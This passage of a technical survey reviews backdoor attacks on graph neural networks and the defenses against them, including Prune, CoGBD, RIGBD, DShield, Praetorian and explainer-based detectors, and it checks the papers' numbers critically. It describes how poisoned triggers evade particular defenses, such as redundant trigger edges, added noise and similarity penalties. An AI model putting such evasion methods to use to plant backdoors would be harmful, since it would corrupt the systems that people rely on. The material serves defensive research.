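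Some baselines in the RIGBD paper are also a problem because they probably come from the UGBA paper, which used a different setup. The results for GTA and UGBA under Prune on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv match the UGBA paper's averages to the hundredth of a point, in both ASR and accuracy. Two independent experiments are unlikely to produce six identical pairs of numbers. The UGBA experiments averaged over three architectures and used 10, 40 and 160 poisoned nodes, while the RIGBD paper describes a GCN and 40, 160 and 565 poisoned nodes. The later rerun supports the conclusion that UGBA gets past Prune, but the older figures are unsuitable for comparing defenses under equal budgets.

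GNNGuard and RobustGCN are harder to judge because their results on the smaller graphs vary widely. With GNNGuard, UGBA's ASR on Flickr was 97 percent in one paper and zero in the other. With RobustGCN, it was 32 percent in the first paper and 92 percent in the second. RobustGCN also lowered accuracy on OGB-arxiv, by as much as 10 percentage points in the RIGBD experiments. On this evidence, neither defense is dependable against backdoors.

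### Comparing nodes with their neighborhoods

CoGBD, the defense from May 2026 that stopped the feature trigger SPEAR, combines the ideas behind the two filters. Prune compares the two ends of an edge and DOMINANT looks for unusual nodes, while CoGBD asks whether a node's features fit its neighborhood as a whole. An autoencoder produces two reconstructions for each node i: $\hat{x}_i$ for its own features $x_i$, and $\hat{m}_i$ for the combined features of its neighbors, $m_i$. The node's error is

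$$e_i = \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x_i - \hat{m}_i \rVert^2$$

The first term is large for a node with unusual features, and the second for a node in an unusual neighborhood. The third grows when the node's actual features differ from its reconstructed neighborhood. The constants α and β set the terms' relative weights.

The defender treats the 3 percent of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. If a suspicious node has no label, CoGBD assumes that it is part of a trigger and cuts its edges. If it has a label, CoGBD assumes that it is poisoned and keeps it as a counterexample. The classifier then trains on

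$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in V_L} w_i^L\,\ell_i - \lambda \sum_{i \in V_S} w_i^S\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the usual classification loss, $V_L$ is the labeled training set and $V_S$ is the set of suspicious labeled nodes. The minus sign pushes the model away from the labels of the nodes in $V_S$. A λ of 0.1 worked best in most tests, since larger values also punished clean nodes that the filter had caught by mistake.

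The weights are meant to reduce the effect of such mistakes by giving less influence to labels with large errors. But the printed formula for a node's suspiciousness has a minus sign that gives the lowest scores to the nodes with the largest errors, the reverse of what the text describes. The weights still seem to help, since weighting all nodes equally lowered accuracy on OGB-arxiv by 1.8 to 4.6 points.

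CoGBD kept the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA at or below 2.9 percent on all four datasets. Clean accuracy was at most one point below that of an undefended GCN on the same poisoned graph. On graphs with no attack, the defense lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

The paper also offers a theorem that, under any effective attack, poisoned nodes agree less with their neighborhoods, on average, than clean nodes do. The proof assumes much of this conclusion. It assumes that clean nodes agree with their neighborhoods at least as well as the average node in the graph, which already implies that the remaining nodes agree no better than clean ones. For injected triggers, it also assumes that the attack reduces agreement by some margin.

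The argument for feature triggers assumes that changing a node's features in the direction of the target class usually makes them less like those of its neighbors. That is plausible in a homophilous graph, where most neighbors belong to the node's true class. But the argument also assumes that the attacker won't make further changes to restore the similarity, because they wouldn't help the attack. An attacker who expects this defense would have good reason to make them, just as UGBA's attacker accepts a similarity penalty to get past Prune.

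On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's trigger nodes had an average similarity of 0.80 to their neighborhoods, close to the 0.83 of clean nodes. CoGBD still found all the trigger nodes and 91 percent of the poisoned nodes, so its reconstruction errors must be a better signal than average similarity. Its main experiments use attacks as published, so they do not test CoGBD against a trigger generator trained to keep these errors small.

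CoGBD does not seem to need to find every poisoned node to keep the ASR low. When GTA used a single trigger node, CoGBD found only 36 percent of the poisoned nodes but all the triggers, and the ASR was 0.1 percent. When UGBA poisoned 1,017 nodes, CoGBD found 59 percent of them, and the ASR was 5.4 percent. The fixed share of 3 percent could become a limit in larger attacks, though. With 3,051 trigger nodes added, the UGBA attack has 4,068 malicious nodes, and 3 percent of the training graph is only about 4,150 nodes. If the attack were larger than that, some malicious nodes would fall outside the 3 percent even with a perfect ranking.

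### An attack that survives purification

A2GBD (Attack-Agnostic Graph Backdoor Defense) is a purification method meant to work without knowledge of the attack (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it against a newer attack on models that learn tasks one after another. They divided the 70 classes of CoraFull, a larger relative of Cora, into 35 tasks and let the attacker interfere only with the first.

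| Defense | ASR, task known | Accuracy, task known | ASR, task unknown | Accuracy, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Outlier detection | 96.5% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 76.6% |
| A2GBD | 91.8% | 84.3% | 89.4% | 68.9% |

"Task known" means the model only has to choose between the two classes of the relevant task. A2GBD reduced the ASR more than any other defense in the comparison, but it lowered accuracy by eight to nine points, and the attack still succeeded about nine times in ten.

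Part of the attack's resistance comes from a penalty that controls how many edges the trigger contains. Without the penalty, A2GBD lowered the ASR to 86.9 percent when the task was known. A larger part may come from the attacker's control of the whole training process for the first task, including the loss function and the weights. Cleaning a graph does not necessarily repair weights that the attacker has already tampered with. The result suggests that continuing to train a model from an untrusted source is risky, but it is much weaker evidence of how A2GBD would perform against an attacker who can only poison data.

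### What pruning costs

Prune deletes a fixed share of edges whether or not there is an attack. On OGB-arxiv, 160 three-node triggers contain at most 640 edges, including those that attach them to the graph. The training graph has roughly 750,000 edges, so cutting a tenth removes about 75,000, more than 99 percent of them genuine citations. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) similarly criticizes defenses that remove nodes because they often discard many clean ones.

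Dai and colleagues found that Prune lowered accuracy on clean graphs from 83.1 to 79.7 percent on Cora, from 46.4 to 43.0 on Flickr and from 65.5 to 62.2 on OGB-arxiv, with no loss on Pubmed. The loss was often smaller on poisoned graphs, even though poisoned nodes make up a tiny share of each graph, so its exact size is uncertain. In the 2026 rerun with GTA, accuracy also fell on Flickr, the only one of the four that is not a citation network, from 45.4 to 42.0 percent.

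Pruning could do much more harm in a graph with low homophily, where genuine edges often join dissimilar nodes. A fraudulent seller, for example, may trade mostly with honest buyers whose profiles are very different from the seller's. Those links are evidence of fraud, and Prune would delete them first. Prune+LD would also discard the labels at both ends, including the seller's, although confirmed fraud labels are usually scarce. An attacker's edges would also stand out less, so the defender would have to cut more of the graph to remove them.

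The experiments on these four datasets do not measure this drawback directly. Outlier detection may suffer less, because an autoencoder can learn that certain kinds of nodes usually have dissimilar neighbors. CoGBD can also learn such patterns, but the third term of its error still penalizes any node that differs from its neighborhood. A defender could leave that term out on such a graph, but this would weaken the protection. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA had an ASR of 79.3 percent against CoGBD without the term.

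## Finding poisoned nodes by unstable predictions, and training against the trigger

An attacker who knows which features a filter inspects can imitate normal ones. RIGBD, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in March 2025, inspects the model's predictions instead. After an attacker attaches a trigger to a node, the node's genuine neighbors usually still indicate its real class, and only the attachment indicates the target class. Removing the attachment should therefore sharply change a backdoored model's prediction.

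### Dropping edges at random

The simplest version of this test deletes one edge at a time. On OGB-arxiv with 565 DPGBA triggers, deleting a trigger edge usually changed the prediction far more than deleting a genuine one. But the test took 43 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of random deletion. It also failed when two edges attached the trigger to a node, because the remaining edge could still carry the trigger's effect.

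RIGBD deletes many edges at once:

1. Train a GCN on the poisoned graph with the labels as given, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Delete each edge with a probability of one half and record the new predictions. Repeat this R times, always starting from the full graph. The main experiments used 20 rounds.
3. Score each node by how far its predictions moved.
4. Rank the labeled nodes by score and take the top node's label as the target class.
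5. Go down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels. The nodes above that point are the suspects.
6. Train a new classifier with a penalty for putting suspects in the target class.

The score is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$s(v) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_v \,\|\, p_v^{(r)}\right)$$

Here $p_v$ contains the class probabilities for node v on the full graph, and $p_v^{(r)}$ contains those in round r. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the target class a probability of 95 percent. If losing the trigger lowers this to 5 percent, the round adds 2.65 to the score. For a clean node whose probability falls from 95 to 90 percent, the round adds only 0.017.

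A single trigger edge has a 1/32 chance (about 3 percent) of surviving five rounds. If several edges attach the trigger, all of them must disappear in the same round to detach it completely. The table shows the chance that this never happens.

| Edges attaching the trigger | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 6.9% |

These odds apply when the node has plenty of other neighbors. If a node would lose all its edges in a round, RIGBD restores them. A poisoned node with no genuine neighbors therefore never loses its trigger, and may escape detection.

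### Why scoring ignores a node's own features

An ordinary GCN counts each node among its own neighbors, but RIGBD's scoring network leaves out these self-connections. If a user has four friends, a plain average that includes the user gives the user's own features a weight of 1/5. Removing two friendships raises this weight to 1/3, so the prediction may change even without a trigger. Without the self-connection, the expected average over two randomly chosen friends equals the average over all four.

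Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for one layer, with a bound that gets tighter as a node has more neighbors. Some clean nodes can still be unstable. For example, the prediction for a user with two very different friends can change when one of them is removed. A trigger should work on nodes with many kinds of features, so ignoring those features during scoring should not hide its effect. The final classifier can use self-connections as usual.

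### The penalty and what it adds

The final classifier f minimizes

$$\sum_{v \in V_S} \log f(v)_{y_t} \;+\; \sum_{v \in V_L \setminus V_S} \ell(f(v), y_v)$$

where $V_S$ is the set of suspects, $V_L$ is the labeled training set and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The first term falls as the model becomes less confident that a suspect belongs to the target class. Lowering that confidence from 10 to 1 percent helps as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.1 percent, so the pressure never stops.

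In the original experiments, RIGBD reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to at most 0.34 percent on all six datasets: Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Flickr, OGB-arxiv and Physics, a network of coauthors. On OGB-arxiv, it found 85 percent of the nodes poisoned by GTA, 91 percent of those poisoned by DPGBA and 96 percent of those poisoned by UGBA. At least 90 percent of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. On graphs without an attack, the defense lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

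The penalty can work even when RIGBD detects few of the poisoned nodes. With only two rounds and a deletion probability of 10 percent, RIGBD found 17.4 percent of the nodes poisoned by DPGBA, close to the 19 percent of single trigger edges expected to be deleted at least once. Training with the penalty on these few suspected nodes reduced the ASR to 1.9 percent, while deleting them and training normally left it at around 80 percent.

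Unlearning the triggers that RIGBD catches probably protects against the others because the generated triggers resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that RIGBD catches the most effective triggers first, and that unlearning them weakens the rest, but at these settings detection seems to depend mostly on which edges were randomly dropped.

Even so, about 98 suspects had to outweigh some 467 poisoned nodes that kept their false labels. The formula as written adds up the penalty over the suspects, so if the model represents the triggers similarly, the false labels should have more influence on training. The code may average the penalty instead, which would give each suspect much more weight.

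The penalty also teaches the model that a trigger is evidence against the target class, which attackers could exploit. In a fraud detector whose target class is "legitimate", a criminal might attach the trigger to an honest rival to get the rival flagged. The experiments do not test this.

### Low-degree nodes and low homophily

A clean node with few links, or with neighbors unlike itself, could also have unstable predictions. Links often join dissimilar nodes in Wisconsin, Cornell and Texas, three graphs of at most about 250 nodes. Zhang and colleagues used UGBA as the attack and averaged scores over ten rounds.

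| Graph | Poisoned nodes | Clean nodes with 2 links | Clean nodes with 1 link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 12.7 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| OGB-arxiv | 10.7 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Flickr | 2.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wisconsin | 6.1 | 1.94 | 0.64 |
| Cornell | 5.2 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| Texas | 4.1 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

On Cora, poisoned nodes score about 19 times as high as clean nodes with two links, but on Texas they score less than three times as high. Nodes with one link probably score lower than those with two because RIGBD always restores a node's last edge.

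With 20 poisoned nodes, DPGBA's ASR fell from 93–100 percent to at most 3.7 percent on the three small graphs. On Texas, however, 30 percent of the suspected nodes were clean. The models' accuracy on these graphs was only 43 to 54 percent, so the tests are weak evidence about larger graphs with low homophily.

The stopping rule may be a bigger problem in practice. If 2 percent of accounts are fraudulent and the target class is "legitimate", RIGBD would go through about 2,500 clean accounts, on average, before reaching two fraudulent ones in a row. It would then penalize the model for calling thousands of honest accounts legitimate. The six main datasets are much more balanced.

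### Feature triggers and conflicting retests

The feature trigger SPEAR kept an ASR of at least 62 percent under RIGBD. It defeats the scoring step because deleting edges does not remove altered features. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, deleting edges around SPEAR's poisoned nodes changed predictions about as little as it did for clean nodes.

Two later papers also disagree about how well RIGBD stops injected triggers: *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, which proposed CoGBD, and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, which proposed a defense called Praetorian in May 2026. Each cell gives the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA under RIGBD, in that order.

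| Dataset | Original experiments | CoGBD experiments | Praetorian experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 9.7%, 13.2%, 12.4% | 57.7%, 92.5%, 75.5% |
| Pubmed | 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.03% | 2.3%, 11.8%, 1.6% | 77.9%, 95.5%, 95.9% |
| Flickr | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 9.8% | 44.7%, 0%, 85.7% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.01%, 0.01%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0.02% | 94.6%, 0%, 61.5% |

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* attributes the failures to RIGBD's sensitivity to the attack's settings. In one test, UGBA's ASR rose from 0.4 to 92.4 percent when the attacker poisoned 10 nodes instead of 40 and lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. The smaller number of poisoned nodes cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also tested 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, using DPGBA, and measured an ASR of 0.05 percent. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, all three papers used the same number of poisoned nodes.

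The paper also suggests that redundant connections keep the predictions stable. This may explain DPGBA's result on OGB-arxiv, where the attack connected each poisoned node to all three trigger nodes. It does not explain GTA's 94.6 percent on the same graph, because GTA relied on a single trigger node there.

RIGBD's way of choosing the target class could make it fragile. If the highest-scoring node is clean and the next two are poisoned, RIGBD infers the wrong class and stops after flagging only that clean node. An attack with two target classes could make the rule fail in the same way. None of the papers reports how often this happens, so the size of the disagreement remains unexplained.

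### Anti-backdoor learning

Anti-backdoor learning, a 2021 defense for image classifiers, identifies poisoned examples by how quickly the model learns them. A trigger is an easy shortcut, so the loss on poisoned images tends to drop early. The defender holds the losses of ordinary examples near a threshold, sets aside a small share of examples with the lowest losses, and trains the model to unlearn them. The defender has to choose the size of this share without knowing how many examples are poisoned.

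The method works less well on graphs. On OGB-arxiv, Zhang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 11 percent for GTA, 34 percent for UGBA and 53 percent for DPGBA. In the CoGBD experiments, the rates were 45, 79 and 51 percent for the same three attacks, and 95 percent for SPEAR. The unlearning step resembles RIGBD's penalty, so the main weakness is probably in finding the poisoned nodes.

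Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *LoSplit*. They found that models do learn poisoned nodes early, with both injected and feature triggers, but that the early drop in loss then spreads to nearby clean nodes, so the losses of the two groups soon overlap. LoSplit therefore looks for the training rounds in which the losses differ most, separates the nodes into groups then, and trains the model to forget the link between the poisoned nodes and their false label. Jin and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the ASR of several kinds of attack.

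### Comparing models trained with and without labels

*DShield* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains two models on the poisoned graph. One learns from the given labels and picks up the backdoor. The other is self-supervised, learning only from features and edges, so false labels cannot mislead it.

Suppose an attacker relabels a paper on genetic algorithms as "theory" and attaches a trigger. The labeled model places the paper close to real theory papers, while the self-supervised model keeps it far away. Yu and colleagues call this semantic drift. For each label y, DShield computes the distances between all pairs of nodes with that label in both models, and keeps only the increases:

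$$D_s^y = \max\left(D_{\text{self-supervised}}^y - D_{\text{labeled}}^y,\ 0\right)$$

If two nodes are 2 units apart in the labeled model and 9 in the self-supervised model, their entry is 7.

This comparison can miss a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned nodes really belong to the target class. DShield therefore also computes which features push the labeled model toward each node's label. In two clean-label attacks on Cora, the poisoned nodes depended on similar features, which set them apart from other nodes with the same label. DShield records these differences in a second matrix and combines it with the first, giving more weight to the matrix whose entries vary more.

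A clustering algorithm then looks for a majority group within each label and treats the remaining nodes as suspects. To find the target class, DShield trains another model and checks for a label whose suspects lie unusually far from its normal nodes. The final training rewards correct answers on normal nodes and penalizes the model for giving suspects their recorded label. Taking the logarithm of the penalty keeps it from growing fast enough to dominate training.

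On Cora, DShield reduced the ASR to 1.3 percent and kept accuracy at 82.2 percent. The ASR was 54.5 percent with Prune, the second-best defense in the comparison. Across all 21 attacks in the evaluation, DShield brought the ASR below 10 percent in most cases. Yu and colleagues also tested five adaptive attacks, including mixtures of ordinary and clean-label poisoning and attackers who knew how DShield works. They report that none got around it. The CoGBD and Praetorian experiments do not include DShield, so there is no direct comparison with these newer defenses.

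DShield assumes that at most half the nodes with any label are poisoned. This assumption can fail when labels are scarce, as they often are. If a tenth of Cora's papers have labels, an average class has about 39 labeled examples, and the 40 poisoned nodes in RIGBD's experiments would outnumber them. The clustering could then classify the poisoned nodes as the normal group.

### Links inside a trigger and influence outside it

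Praetorian scores every node in two ways. For the first score, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct hidden features from the surrounding nodes. A node scores highly when its features are unusually easy to reconstruct, because the nodes of a generated trigger often follow a tight pattern and so help to predict each other. Outlier detection does the opposite, treating nodes with large reconstruction errors as suspicious. Praetorian's score therefore catches DPGBA, whose triggers avoid looking like outliers.

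The second score measures a node's influence on its neighbors. Praetorian hides the features of node i and measures how much the predictions for its neighbors change:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \left[\mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \bar{p}_j) + \mathrm{JS}(p_j \,\|\, \bar{p}_j)\right]$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbors, $p_j$ and $\bar{p}_j$ are the predictions before and after hiding the features, and JS is a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Hiding features leaves the edges in place, so the number of edges attaching the trigger matters less than in RIGBD.

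Praetorian combines the scores and passes them along the edges to labeled nodes, so that a suspicious trigger also makes the node it poisons suspicious. It then looks for a clear gap between high and low scores. If the scores do not fall into two groups, it reports no attack and leaves the model unchanged. Otherwise, it removes the suspicious nodes from the ordinary training data and trains the model not to predict the target class for poisoned or trigger nodes.

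In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, this defense lowered the average ASR of four attacks on four datasets from 85.0 to 0.55 percent. Its accuracy was 0.6 points lower than that of models trained on clean graphs. With RIGBD, the average ASR in the same tests was 55.4 percent. Both scores were necessary on OGB-arxiv. Without the influence score, GTA's ASR was 96 percent, and without the reconstruction score, DPGBA's was 93 percent.

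The experiments also confirm the value of training against the trigger. Praetorian found an average of 95 percent of the poisoned nodes and 91 percent of the trigger nodes, but when these were deleted and the model was trained normally, the attack success rate still averaged 66 percent.

The paper supports its two scores with a theorem. It divides a trigger's total effect into the effects of its individual nodes and the extra effect of their combinations. If the total is at least Θ, one part must be at least Θ/2. This is a simple consequence of the triangle inequality, and it concerns exact quantities that are too expensive to compute. It does not guarantee that Praetorian's two scores will detect a trigger, so the adaptive tests matter more:

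- Attackers who copied the whole defense and trained DPGBA against it had an ASR of 98 percent without the defense and zero with it. But accuracy on Cora ended at 68 percent, about 15 points below normal. Even a model trained on clean data scored only 66 percent when the test graph contained these triggers, so they could still do damage without a backdoor.
- Attackers who used weak triggers in training and full-strength ones at test time had an average ASR of 85 percent without the defense and zero with it.
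- With several target classes, the ASR fell from 90 percent to zero for DPGBA and from 96 to 2 percent for UGBA.
- Triggers of a single node on correctly labeled examples were harder to find and kept an ASR of up to 18 percent.

Adding strong random noise to large triggers did get past Praetorian. On Cora, an ASR of 80 percent required at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and accuracy fell by at least 10 points. The paper presents this loss as the trade-off for evading the defense. But on Pubmed, the attacker reached 80 percent with 640 poisoned nodes or triggers of about 50 nodes, and the reported minimum accuracy loss was only 2 points. The paper argues that checking the number of links would expose such large triggers.

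Praetorian is also slow, because it has to hide one node at a time. Computing the scores took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv. According to the paper, Praetorian could flag genuine nodes with unusual influence, such as hubs, and training against their correct labels could make the model less accurate on them.

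## Using explanation methods to find triggers

Praetorian hides nodes one at a time to see which predictions depend on them. Explainers also score how much a prediction depended on each edge, node or feature. Researchers developed them for other purposes, such as showing a chemist which atoms led a model to classify a molecule as toxic, but since 2022 several defenses have used these scores to look for triggers.

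### Two ways to score an edge

GNNExplainer learns a mask for each graph it explains. The mask contains a number between 0 and 1 for every edge and node, which sets how much of that edge or node the model receives. Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, write its objective as

$$\min_{M_E,\,M_V}\ L(y, f(G_M)) + \lambda\bigl(\lVert M_E\rVert + \lVert M_V\rVert + H(M_E) + H(M_V)\bigr)$$

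where $M_E$ and $M_V$ are the edge and node masks and $G_M$ is the masked graph. The loss L is low when the model still predicts y from the masked graph. The norms keep the masks small, and the entropy terms H push their values toward 0 or 1. The parts with the highest values form the explanatory subgraph.

Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, does not learn a mask. It raises the weights of all edges together from 0 to 1 and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each one:

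$$s_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha m)}{\partial m_e}\,d\alpha$$

Here m gives every edge a weight of 1, and F is the model's output for the predicted class. If the node features stay fixed, the scores add up to the output with all edges minus the output with none.

Both methods handle redundant edges poorly. Suppose either of two trigger edges is enough to produce the target class. GNNExplainer can preserve the prediction with just one of them, and its size penalty favors dropping the other. Integrated gradients divides the attribution between them, so in the simplest case each edge scores 0.5.

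### The argument for detection and its weak points

The case for using explainers has four steps:

1. A backdoored model's prediction for a triggered input depends mainly on the trigger.
2. An explainer reports this dependence accurately.
3. Triggered inputs therefore have unusual explanations.
4. The defender can remove the highlighted part, and with it the trigger.

Explanation methods may miss a trigger when the model's prediction depends on many parts of the graph at once. Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, point out that if 80 of a graph's 100 edges belong to the trigger, no single edge stands out. The feature trigger by Dong and colleagues could cause the same problem, because it alters a fifth of a graph's nodes.

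Explainers are also unreliable. When Downer and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on triggered graphs, it highlighted all six trigger edges in an example from MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. In a protein graph it highlighted both trigger and clean parts, and in a DBLP graph it missed most of the trigger edges. Two other explainers were similarly inconsistent.

Even an accurate explanation of a backdoored prediction may look ordinary, because clean predictions can also depend on a small subgraph. For example, a single chemical group can make a molecule mutagenic, and a model that has learned this will depend on a few atoms much as a backdoored model depends on a trigger.

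Removing the part of the graph that an explanation method highlights can also fail. The SPEAR attack, which defeated the RIGBD defense in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, has no trigger edge to remove. In a sparse graph, deleting a few edges may remove the information the model needs to predict the correct class.

### Comparing explanations across graphs

Jiang and Li proposed the first explanation-based detector for graph classification. Their score is the drop in the model's confidence when the explanatory subgraph S is removed, minus the drop when only S is kept. The confidence on the full graph cancels out, which leaves

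$$\text{ES} = f(S)_y - f(G \setminus S)_y$$

If the model gives the target class a probability of 95 percent on the trigger alone and 10 percent on the rest of the graph, the score is 0.85. A clean graph scores 0.10 if the probabilities for its two parts are 70 and 60 percent. The defender flags any incoming graph that scores higher than every graph in a clean validation set, then deletes its most important edges. On MUTAG, this lowered the attack success rate of random subgraph triggers from 77 to 5 percent. Most of the triggered graphs that the detector missed were sparse.

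*XGBD* (Guan, Du and Liu, 2023) needs no clean validation data. It trains a model on the poisoned dataset, extracts an explanatory subgraph of at most four or six nodes from each training graph, and adds the subgraph's direct neighbors. It then gives the model only this part of the graph. If the loss on the recorded label is below 0.00001, which means the model is more than 99.999 percent confident in that label, it flags the graph as poisoned.

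The table shows each detector's AUC, where 50 percent is equivalent to guessing. Each cell lists the AUC for SBA, for triggers placed on the most important nodes, and for GTA, in that order.

| Dataset | Jiang and Li's score | Anti-backdoor learning | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 61, 65, 66% | 84, 87, 76% | 94, 90, 88% |
| AIDS | 62, 63, 60% | 83, 84, 84% | 78, 84, 74% |
| ENZYMES | 63, 58, 54% | 83, 84, 67% | 96, 87, 88% |

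XGBD did best on two datasets, but on AIDS it did no better than looking at the training loss. The paper reports accuracies of 92 to 98 percent, but a detector that called every graph clean would score 90 percent, because only 10 percent of the graphs were poisoned. Jiang and Li's score did much worse here than in their own paper, perhaps partly because Guan and colleagues computed it with GNNExplainer instead of integrated gradients.

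Downer and colleagues combine seven statistics, including Jiang and Li's score, the model's confidence on the explanatory subgraph, how densely that subgraph is connected, and how quickly GNNExplainer's loss falls. A statistic counts as suspicious if it is below the 25th percentile or above the 75th percentile for clean validation graphs, depending on which direction is expected for triggers. The recommended setting flags a graph with at least two suspicious statistics.

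The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned graphs caught with the share of flagged graphs that are really poisoned. The right baseline is the F1 score of a detector that flags everything, which depends on how common poisoned graphs are. The paper gives a poisoning rate of 20 percent, but this does not fit its results. At the strictest setting, which flags almost nothing, accuracy should be about 80 percent, but it was between 42 and 55 percent for most attacks and 13 percent for clean-label attacks. Poisoned graphs therefore seem to have made up about half of most test sets and almost nine-tenths of the clean-label ones. The last column below uses these estimates.

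| Attack | F1, recommended setting | F1 if every graph is flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Random subgraphs on the least important nodes | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Motifs | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Clean-label random subgraphs | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The detector clearly helps against random subgraphs, but the results give no evidence that it works against motifs or clean-label attacks. Using an explainer to hide triggers on unimportant nodes did not help the attacker, probably because those nodes become important once a model has learned the trigger.

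The detector also flagged many clean graphs, roughly 17 percent of them when the triggers were random subgraphs, judging by the reported averages. At that rate, if 5 percent of a training set were poisoned, about four of every five flagged graphs would be clean.

Poisoned graphs that a detector misses also matter, because a few can be enough to plant a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GCleaner, filtered poisoned AIDS datasets and trained new models on what remained. The attack success rate was still 17 to 52 percent after filtering with Jiang and Li's detector and 9 to 32 percent after filtering with XGBD. GTA remained the most effective attack in both cases.

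### E-SAGE: cutting edges at prediction time

*E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the backdoor in a node classifier and tries to remove the trigger from each input. Before classifying a node, the defender scores the surrounding edges with integrated gradients. If the highest score exceeds a threshold β, the defender cuts that edge and scores the edges again.

The repetition is necessary because one trigger edge can hide the importance of another. It stops when no score exceeds β or when the number of cuts reaches a quarter of the node's links, with at least one cut allowed. The threshold depends on the node's degree:

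$$\beta = 0.45 + \frac{0.35}{1 + e^{1.2(\deg - 3.5)}}$$

The threshold is 0.78 for a node with one link and 0.45 for a node with ten. The higher threshold protects nodes with few links, because losing a genuine neighbor harms them more.

The results are averages over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, and the triggers have three nodes. Each cell lists the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense, with Prune, and with E-SAGE.

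| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 37.7, 8.2, 7.8% | 50.3, 8.8, 4.3% | 0, 0, 0% |
| GTA | 95.0, 6.7, 4.7% | 90.0, 4.3, 4.5% | 98.6, 6.9, 0.5% |
| UGBA | 80.1, 75.8, 6.1% | 93.2, 92.9, 6.4% | 97.6, 97.7, 0.1% |

E-SAGE's main advantage is against UGBA, whose triggers resemble their neighbors closely enough to pass Prune's similarity test. The explainer still detects these triggers because they have to change the prediction. Some of the remaining ASR may come from nodes that already belonged to the target class, which the paper's formula counts as successes.

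E-SAGE lowered the accuracy of clean models on Cora from 82.9 to 77.7 percent, a larger drop than Prune caused. It did not lower accuracy on Pubmed or Flickr.

Yuan and colleagues also report that E-SAGE lowered the ASR when UGBA attached two or three triggers to the same node. The limit on cuts could still be a weakness. If a node has four genuine neighbors and three triggers, the published algorithm cuts at most two of its seven edges, so at least one trigger stays attached. Three fully redundant triggers could also split the attribution equally. If F is a probability, each edge would then score about 0.33, below every threshold, and the defender would cut nothing.

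The experiments do not include DPGBA, feature triggers or an attacker who knows about E-SAGE.

### GCleaner: recovering a trigger and unlearning it

GCleaner, the 2024 defense that generates its own triggers and trains a graph classifier to ignore them, uses explainers in both stages. In the first stage, GNNExplainer ranks the nodes of each clean graph by importance, and the defender replaces a few of the least important ones with a generated trigger. If the trigger gives different graphs similar embeddings while their important nodes are still in place, it must override those nodes, as a real backdoor trigger does. The explainer doesn't need to find the attacker's trigger at this stage, which avoids the least reliable step in the detection argument.

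Generated triggers that Zhang and colleagues placed at random still made the model misclassify graphs, but they were less useful for repairing it. On AIDS, the attack success rate after unlearning was 15 to 31 percent, compared with 2 to 7 percent when GNNExplainer chose the position. Random placement can overwrite important nodes, so the prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

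For the second stage, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean graphs and freezes it as a teacher, $F_0$. The backdoored model F then trains to minimize

$$\lVert F(G') - F(G)\rVert^2 + \lVert F(G) - F_0(G)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_l \lVert C_l(G') - C_l(G)\rVert$$

where G is a clean graph and G′ is the same graph with the recovered trigger. The first term trains the model to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its ordinary predictions. In the third, $C_l$ is a heat map of the nodes that matter in layer l. Grad-CAM, another gradient-based explainer, computes the value for node n as

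$$C_l(n) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k h_{n,k}\Bigr)$$

where $h_{n,k}$ is the kth number in the node's representation and $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that number.

Against SBA on AIDS, the first term alone lowered the ASR from 95.8 to 9.7 percent, but also lowered accuracy from 97.1 to 79.1 percent. Adding the teacher raised accuracy to 92.4 percent, but also raised the ASR to 13.0 percent. Adding the heat maps raised accuracy to 95.4 percent and lowered the ASR to 6.6 percent. Heat maps from GNNExplainer gave an ASR of 17.0 percent in this test, which was worse than using no heat maps.

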